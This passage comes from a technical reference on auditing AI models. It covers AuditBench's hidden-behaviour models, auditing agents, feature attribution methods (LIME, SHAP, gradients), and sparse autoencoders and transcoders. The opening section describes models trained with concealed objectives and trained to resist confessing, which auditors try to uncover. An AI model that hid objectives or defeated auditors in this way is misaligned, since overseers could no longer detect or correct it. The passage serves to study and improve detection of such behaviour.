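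*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. The behaviours include secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and asking a model directly doesn't reveal them. An AI agent audits the models, and the researchers vary its tools to see which ones help.

The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that use a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. Some tools that had worked well on their own barely helped the agent, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap. An agent may fail to use a tool at the right moment or misread its output.

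The AuditBench result is harder to reconcile with the first game, in which the teams with access to internals won. But those teams specialised in tools for examining internals, and they also had the training data. AuditBench shows that providing a tool isn't enough, and that researchers should measure whether the auditor finds more with it than without it. White-box access may still be useful, since a better auditor might get more out of it.

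In AuditBench, the same behaviour was easier or harder to find depending on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Training models more strongly not to confess made auditing harder still. An auditor could not predict these differences from a model's size alone.

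### Models as auditors

More capable models are harder to test, but they can also do some of the testing. AuditBench relies on an AI agent to carry out audits that previously took a team of specialists. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had already tried an agent on the model from the first auditing game. Working alone, the agent identified the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%, and newer models may well do better.

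The rule of three shows how much an imperfect automated judge could add. Suppose a human expert catches 95% of failures but has time to check only 1,000 answers. If she finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/950, or about 0.32%. If a model that catches only half the failures checks a million answers and also finds none, the bound is 3/500,000, or 0.0006%, which is more than 500 times tighter.

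This calculation assumes that the auditing model misses failures at random. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as a clever but invalid legal argument, having it check more answers won't reveal that kind. An auditing model with the same training data as the model under test could easily have the same blind spots. A sensible auditor would therefore read some of the answers that the auditing model passed, and plant known failures among the answers it checks to see which ones it misses.

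Recent evidence on models' judgment is less encouraging. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, which may explain why models are worse at judgment. Auditing involves both checkable work and judgment. A model can run a million prompts and check whether each piece of code passes its tests, but deciding what to test for is closer to the work the models did badly for METR.

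## Scores that say which inputs mattered

Someone choosing what to test can start by finding out which inputs the model's decision depended on. Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to one output, and usually present the scores as a bar chart or heat map. Many need only black-box access to the model.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability of repayment from income and savings alone, and gives 0.9 to an applicant with a high income and large savings. To score the two inputs, a tool has to determine what the model would output without them. Few models accept a blank, so the tool fills in the missing input with the values of other applicants, one after another, and averages the outputs to get a value, v.

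| Inputs the model knows | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Savings | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The two inputs together raise the output by 0.7. Income alone adds 0.3 and savings alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when the model receives both, and attribution methods differ in how they treat it.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. For a text it deletes words, and for a picture it greys out patches. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

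Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's output for the altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing at most ten words.

In a stripped-down version for the loan, the four rows of the table serve as the copies. Let D² be the number of missing inputs, and choose σ so that each missing input halves the weight. The best fit is then

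g = 0.07 + 0.50 × income + 0.30 × savings

where each input is 1 if the model knows it and 0 if not. Income scores 0.50 and savings 0.30. The fit gives this applicant 0.87 instead of 0.9, because a plain sum can't represent a gain that requires both inputs. With a much smaller σ, the scores approach 0.60 and 0.40. Nothing about the loan determines which σ is right.

LIME can still reveal which words a model relies on. Ribeiro's team tested it on models that used at most ten words per text, so that the right answer was known, and it found more than 90% of those words. They also applied it to a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a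 quirk of the collection, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

With more than a few inputs, LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run can give somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

### Dividing the credit by a rule

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's score is the average change it causes in the model's prediction.

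If income comes first, it adds 0.3 and savings then adds 0.4. If savings comes first, it adds 0.1 and income then adds 0.6. Income's share is the average of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.45, and savings' share is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.7, the whole gain. For M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, where |S| is the size of the group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

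Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by proving that only Shapley's rule meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's score must never fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The LIME fit above fails the first condition because it gives 0.87 rather than 0.9. The same kind of regression produces Shapley's shares if its weights force the fit through 0.2 and 0.9 and count the two middle rows of the table equally.

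The work of computing exact shares grows quickly with the number of inputs. A form with 20 inputs has about a million groups, and one with 50 has more than 10¹⁵. Some models allow shortcuts. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the inputs are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. That is easy for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and networks with a common type of S-shaped unit, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, for which no fast method is known.

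Logistic regression is among the hard cases, although it is the readable three-weight score from the start of this reference. The difficulty comes from converting the weighted sum to a probability. Explaining the weighted sum itself avoids this, because the sum is a linear model. The problem also arises only for forms with many inputs, since three inputs give only eight groups. But Van den Broeck's team found that exact scores become intractable for linear regression too once the inputs depend on one another, even in a very simple way.

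Software estimates the scores from a sample of groups. Where that is too slow, developers train a second model to predict them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this for fraud detection, where an answer has to arrive within milliseconds. For one version of SHAP, their second model picked the same top input as the slower calculation about 90% of the time. In such a system, the analyst's bar chart shows the second model's estimates of how much each input mattered to the first.

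### What counts as a missing input

Lundberg and Lee's proof takes v as given, but somebody has to define it. In the table, the tool filled in the missing income with values from all applicants, whatever their savings, which researchers call the interventional version. But people with large savings usually earn more, so the conditional version draws income values only from applicants with savings similar to hers. Suppose this changes v(savings) from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves the other values the same.

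In either order, income now adds 0.30 and savings adds 0.40, so these are their shares. The ranking has reversed, although the model, the applicant and the output of 0.9 have not changed.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, weight halves with each missing input | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| LIME, very small σ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| SHAP, interventional | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.30 | 0.40 |

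(In real data the correlation would raise v(income) as well, because high earners tend to have savings. With two inputs, savings ranks first whenever v(savings) is larger than v(income), so the reversal holds as long as v(income) stays below 0.6.)

The person who configures the software can see this choice if she knows to look for it, but the applicant sees only a bar chart. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, remark that users rarely see the mathematical choices behind the scores. The original SHAP paper is easy to misread on this point because it defines the scores by the conditional version, then suggests approximating them as if the inputs were independent, which gives the interventional version.

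Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on what the scores are for. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP score and replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. The conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that were merely correlated with the ones the model used, and changing those inputs does not affect the prediction.

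In another test, Chen's team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to identify those genes. Conditional scores recovered more of them than interventional scores did. The team also trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the conditional scores still gave body mass index some credit. An auditor might want this behavior, even though it looks like an error. If a lender has removed sex from its model but the model infers it from occupation, interventional scores give sex a zero, while conditional scores can expose the connection.

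Each version also has technical problems. The interventional one runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a large fortune with no income at any age, where its output may be meaningless. The conditional one requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that this is a modelling task of its own. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional scores are very sensitive to sparse data. If only one past applicant had savings like hers, that person's income would determine the score.

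One repair is to split each score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the dependence between inputs, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does. For the loan, a chart could split the score for savings into 0.25 from the model and 0.15 from the correlation between savings and income. This chart would be less misleading than a single bar but harder to read.

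### Heat maps from gradients

A picture has so many pixels that removing them in groups takes a long time. Gradient methods are faster, but they need white-box access. The basic version produces a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to how much a slight change to it would change the output.

A small change can be a poor guide to a large contribution. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.04 for each thousand dollars of savings up to ten thousand, and stays flat after that. For an applicant with twenty thousand, the gradient is zero, as though her savings had played no part. The method of integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance:

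IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline b of zero savings, the slope is 0.04 per thousand dollars on the first half of the path and zero on the second half. The average slope is 0.02, so savings of twenty thousand dollars get a score of 0.4, which is what they contributed. With a baseline of ten thousand, their score would be zero.

Some popular maps depend little on the model they are supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps made from plain gradients did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it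 works back through the layers, produced almost the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo's team randomized several groups of layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. A person looking at the picture would probably have accepted it as an explanation. When the team trained networks on shuffled labels, the maps still traced the shape of a handwritten digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

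Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. The test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer designed to be readable, and the model's maps changed a great deal when the weights did. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still misrepresent what the model does with the picture.

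### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a refused loan for which one tool showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

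Krishna's team then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient had almost no correlation across pixels (0.001).

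Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with their smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients measure how a small change in an input would affect the output, while integrated gradients measure how much the input contributed compared with a baseline. In the savings example, plain gradients correctly gave 0 and integrated gradients correctly gave 0.4.

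Explanation tools seem to disagree more as complexity grows. They disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, and more on a credit dataset with twenty inputs than on the defendants' data with seven. Part of that increase may arise because two rankings can differ in more ways when there are more inputs to rank. Still, the choice of tool appears to matter most for the models that most need explaining.

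When Krishna's team showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule. Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make these tools produce misleading explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This reduces conflicts between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right when the model was trained to produce it.

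### Limits that a better algorithm can't remove

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that an applicant can't in general learn this from SHAP or integrated gradients. The theorem covers every method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average, provided the method scores each input separately when the inputs don't interact.

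A SHAP score does not show whether increasing an input would raise or lower a model's output. If a model has only one input, that input's SHAP score is the model's output for an applicant minus its average output for all applicants. Suppose two lenders use models whose only input is savings. Both models give 0.7 to an applicant with $20,000 in savings and average 0.5 over all applicants, so her savings get a score of +0.2 in each. But near $20,000, one model's output may rise with savings while the other's falls. Advice to save more would then help her with one lender and hurt her with the other.

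Bilodeau's team showed that such pairs exist for any applicant and any pair of local behaviours, provided the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks are. Suppose an auditor uses only the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let a be the rate of correct answers she can guarantee for rising models, and b the rate for falling ones. Then

a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves a + b = 1. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where all of these methods get the direction right.

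This result is a worst case over all possible models, and training might rarely produce the models on which the methods fail. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well each method's scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, no method did much better than chance.

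*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which arises when a model is retrained. Suppose income and taxes paid rise and fall together almost perfectly. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on taxes. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs. The only way to avoid this conflict between faithfulness and stability is to leave the two inputs unranked. The proof takes four lines and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. The paper also offers a template companies can use to disclose how unstable their rankings are. A regulator who compares this year's chart with last year's would need that information, because a new top reason may result only from retraining.

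### Stating the question

Defenders of attribution accept most of these results but blame them on vague questions. Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements to five choices: how the method defines a missing input, what it compares the case with, which path it follows from one to the other, how it alters the input, and what quantity it passes back through a network. Every method makes at least one of these choices, so no score is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

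In a weighted sum such as the three-weight credit score, an input's interventional SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the comparison group's average. Late payments have a weight of −0.8, and the applicant has two. Compared with all applicants, who average 0.5 late payments, her record scores −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. Compared with refused applicants, who average three, the same record scores −0.8 × (−1) = +0.8. If a chart omits the comparison, readers can't tell whether two late payments are good or bad. When the comparison is stated, both scores are exact and anyone can check them.

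This also explains why the scores worked so well in the LendingClub experiment. Chen's team measured how the predicted log odds of default, which are a weighted sum, change when an input moves to the average. For a linear model, the interventional score measures exactly that change. Bilodeau's experiments tested the effects of small input changes in networks, which the scores don't measure.

The reply is convincing, but it also weakens the case for using scores at all. Once an auditor has a question precise enough to select the right method, she can often answer it by querying the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether any of ten inputs noticeably affects it. Such a check would find over 90% of real effects and raise no false alarms. That is a lot of queries for one case, though a computer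 can run them on a small model in seconds. Scores are more useful earlier, when a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody yet knows which ones to test.

### What people do with the scores

A checklist also helps only readers who understand it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income model with planted faults. Five used SHAP, six used a readable type of model with similar charts, and all had a tutorial.

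Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, a problem they could see without the charts. Only four noticed that someone had filled in missing ages with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. One noticed that three categories of employer were the same employer under different names. Few could describe accurately what the charts showed. Kaur's team concluded from these sessions and a survey of 197 data scientists that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when the researchers gave them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though experienced participants were less inclined to do so.

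Letting people see inside a model doesn't automatically help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs and whether people could see inside the model. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people could more easily work out the predictions of a model with few inputs, but neither change affected how willingly they followed it. Seeing inside could even make them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in. The models were themselves readable, so unfaithful explanations weren't the cause.

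The most favourable evidence comes from Ribeiro's team, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The team showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

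Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a more demanding trial in 2026. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, some with no explanation and some with one of eight versions of SHAP. No version made the participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident. The usual technical measures of explanation quality, such as how quickly the model's certainty drops when the top inputs are removed, didn't predict which explanations people found clear or useful. With 37 people, the trial could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but the result is still a poor sign for a tool meant to help people catch a model's mistakes.

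The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. The students judged a whole classifier with one crude fault that anyone could recognise in a picture. A fraud analyst has to judge a single payment, and she can't tell whether the customer is a thief just from knowing that the model reacted to a large amount and a new device.

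## Replacement networks that stand in for the model

Attribution scores relate a model's inputs to its output but leave out the steps in between. To follow those steps, an auditor has to interpret activations, but superposition makes a large model's units hard to label individually. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model with units that are easier to label, and interpret that network instead. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that when someone says a unit stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the unit often belongs to the second network and not to the model.

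### Rebuilding an activation from a few units

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it in two steps:

z = φ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for each unit and adds a constant. The function φ then sets negative results to zero, so z holds one number per unit, and most of them are zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each unit's number by that unit's own direction, which is a list as long as x, and adds up the results. Training looks for weights that make this total small on average:

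‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second adds a penalty for each active unit, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

The earlier example of five features in two dimensions, 72° apart, shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the autoencoder has one unit per feature and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. With suitable weights, the encoder sets the other four units to zero, and the first unit alone rebuilds the activation. The two neighbouring units, at strength 1.62 each, would rebuild it just as well, but their penalty would be 3.24λ instead of λ. Training therefore favours the description with one unit. In a real model nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers have to hope that the description with the lowest penalty matches what the model uses.

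The units start out without labels. Researchers collect the passages in which a unit is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. To test the resulting label, they mark words in other passages and ask a language model whether those are the words that activate the unit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found labels written by people more reliable, but they also made mistakes in their own labels. When they studied addition, where they could check a unit on every possible problem, they found they had mislabelled some units. They had thought one meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

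### Linking units into a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes in the same numbers, h, as a layer's feed-forward stage and predicts that stage's output:

W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

Ameisen's team, at Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose units contribute to the predicted output of their own layer and of every later one. Its sparsity penalty is

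λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is how active unit i is, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of its directions and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active units.

To explain one output, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which links the active units to each other, to the prompt's tokens and to the output. The link from unit s to unit t has the strength

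A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The links into a unit add up to its total input. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with invented numbers. If a "Texas" unit has activity 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" unit has weight 0.6, that link contributes 1.2. If a "say a capital" unit contributes 0.5 and everything else 0.1, the total is 1.8, and two thirds of it comes from "Texas".

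These sums are exact only because the researchers fill two gaps with material from the original model. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so they add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes in from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The graph then reproduces the model's output on that prompt by construction. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same next token only half the time. (The test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

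### How large the stand-in is

Ladner and Althoff examined sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and 124 million parameters. Each autoencoder has 24,576 units. Its encoder and decoder each have 24,576 × 768 = 18.9 million weights, and the constants add about 25,000. That makes 37.8 million parameters per layer and 453 million for all 12 layers, 3.7 times as many as the model itself has. A transcoder with the same number of units is eight times the size of the feed-forward stage it imitates, which has 4.7 million parameters.

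Cross-layer transcoders are larger still, because each unit has a separate direction for every layer it contributes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million units for Google's Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. At six operations per parameter and token, that implies about 63 billion parameters, 24 times as many as Gemma has. Even so, the training takes only roughly 210 hours on one high-end AI chip.

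The total size of a replacement network matters little to someone reading a single activation, because few of its units are active at once. At GPT-2's sixth layer, an average of 74 of the 24,576 units are active, so an auditor can look at 74 labelled numbers instead of 768 unlabelled ones. As with a mixture of experts, how hard one prediction is to follow depends on the part of the network that is active.

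The full dictionary matters for claims about more than one input. The 12 autoencoders have 294,912 units in total, and checking each label for one minute would take about two and a half years of full-time work. A small change to the input can activate many new units. Ladner and Althoff counted the units that could become active somewhere in a region of activations around a sentence, chosen to cover its paraphrases, and found an average of 8,433, about a third of one autoencoder's dictionary.

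### What a graph costs to read

Even with few units active per token, circuits built from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes for short prompts, according to Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and the links can run into the millions. Ameisen's team prunes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then sort the remaining nodes into groups by hand. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person.

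In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million units, and got "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each good account takes about eight hours of expert time. One person would need a year to analyze a thousand prompts and would produce about 250 accounts, each covering only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

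Some of the failures are on prompts an auditor would care about. In one test, Claude correctly picked answer (B), 1945, for the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a unit active on the correct answer had led to "B", but not how the model had recognised the answer as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing code with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

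Birardi's automated pipeline reduces the initial analysis from hours to minutes. It tries each unit on several related prompts and uses fixed rules to group units that respond alike. Across five prompts, the units it kept carried 54% of the influence from the input to the output. In the full graphs, before any simplification, units carried 70% and error nodes accounted for the other 30%.

### What happens when a sentence is reworded

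An auditor would want an explanation to hold when the same request is worded differently. Ladner and Althoff tested whether explanations do, using five families of open models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaces every content word before the chosen word. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence.

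For each sentence, they recorded how far each number in the chosen word's activation varied across the paraphrases. These ranges define a box of possible activations. They then searched the box for the point that most changed which 20 units were most active. The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 20 that share 10 units have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers.

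| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
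| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 units stay, and 0.13 means fewer than five do. The two GPT-2 rows differ greatly even though the model is the same, so much of the instability depends on the tool.

These figures describe the worst point the search found, and the box includes combinations of values that may not arise from any real sentence. The same limit applies to the paper's opening example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active units have biological labels, and the researchers searched the box for a point that suppressed all four. The example makes them appear to drop out after a harmless change of "someone" to "somebody", but it doesn't establish that this change would fool an auditor.

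A search can show only that the worst error is at least as large as the largest one it finds. To prove an upper limit on the error, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that calculates with ranges of numbers. Suppose one number in an activation lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 1.5 times its value minus 0.2. The rebuilt number then lies between 0.4 and 1.0. A crude verifier, which compares only the two ranges, can prove only that the error is at most 0.6. A better one also tracks how both numbers depend on the same input, and can prove that the error is at most 0.2.

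For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proved limit was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing caused in the model's own activations. Both the errors found and the limits proved grew in later layers, so loose proofs can't be the only reason the limits grew. Ladner and Althoff consider the autoencoders at later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. The gap also widened with depth in the other models' autoencoders.

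They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors it could make anywhere in the box. The proved limit on error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active units fell from 74 to 14. The autoencoder rebuilt ordinary sentences slightly less well. The median limit was still about 50, while a typical box extends only about 0.7 from its centre. The real errors may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out very large ones. Only two or three of the top 20 units provably stayed in place.

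The autoencoder may not cause all of this. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful account of the model has to change when its prediction does. A fairer test of the tool would count only the paraphrases that leave the prediction the same.

### Good scores on random networks

A label can be stable and accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in much the same way Adebayo's team had tested heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. For the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained original. The scores fell nearly to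 chance only in a control test, where the researchers kept the trained weights but fed the model a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared.

This is probably because a random network still handles the same word the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit for "river", and that label will pass the test. Heap's team did find a difference that the scores don't reflect. In the trained model, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features, while units in the random copies still responded to only one or a few words.

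In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each unit's direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. Autoencoders restricted in these ways scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The same team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. That is a serious weakness for an auditor looking for behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

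### Several explanations for one network

A network that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly may still compute them differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation and found that they did not. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the network's internal states, and a single algorithm could match them in more than one place.

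Addition in language models may be a case of this. Attribution graphs show units that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like the rotations in the clock-face network. In a joint review by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures, because training optimises them to preserve information but not its shape. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many prompts to see the general method.

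The two accounts can both be true, since a set of lookup entries can describe a rotation piece by piece. But they lead to different expectations about untested numbers, because a table can lack an entry, while a rotation should work for every number in its range.

### Simpler tools on practical tasks

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people catch problems. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take far less compute. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

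In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise matched the autoencoders' results with simple methods on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they studied a realistic failure, in which a web-browsing agent tries to use buttons and search boxes that are not on the page. Ready-made sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable units behind the error, but a linear probe predicted it before the agent had produced a word, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

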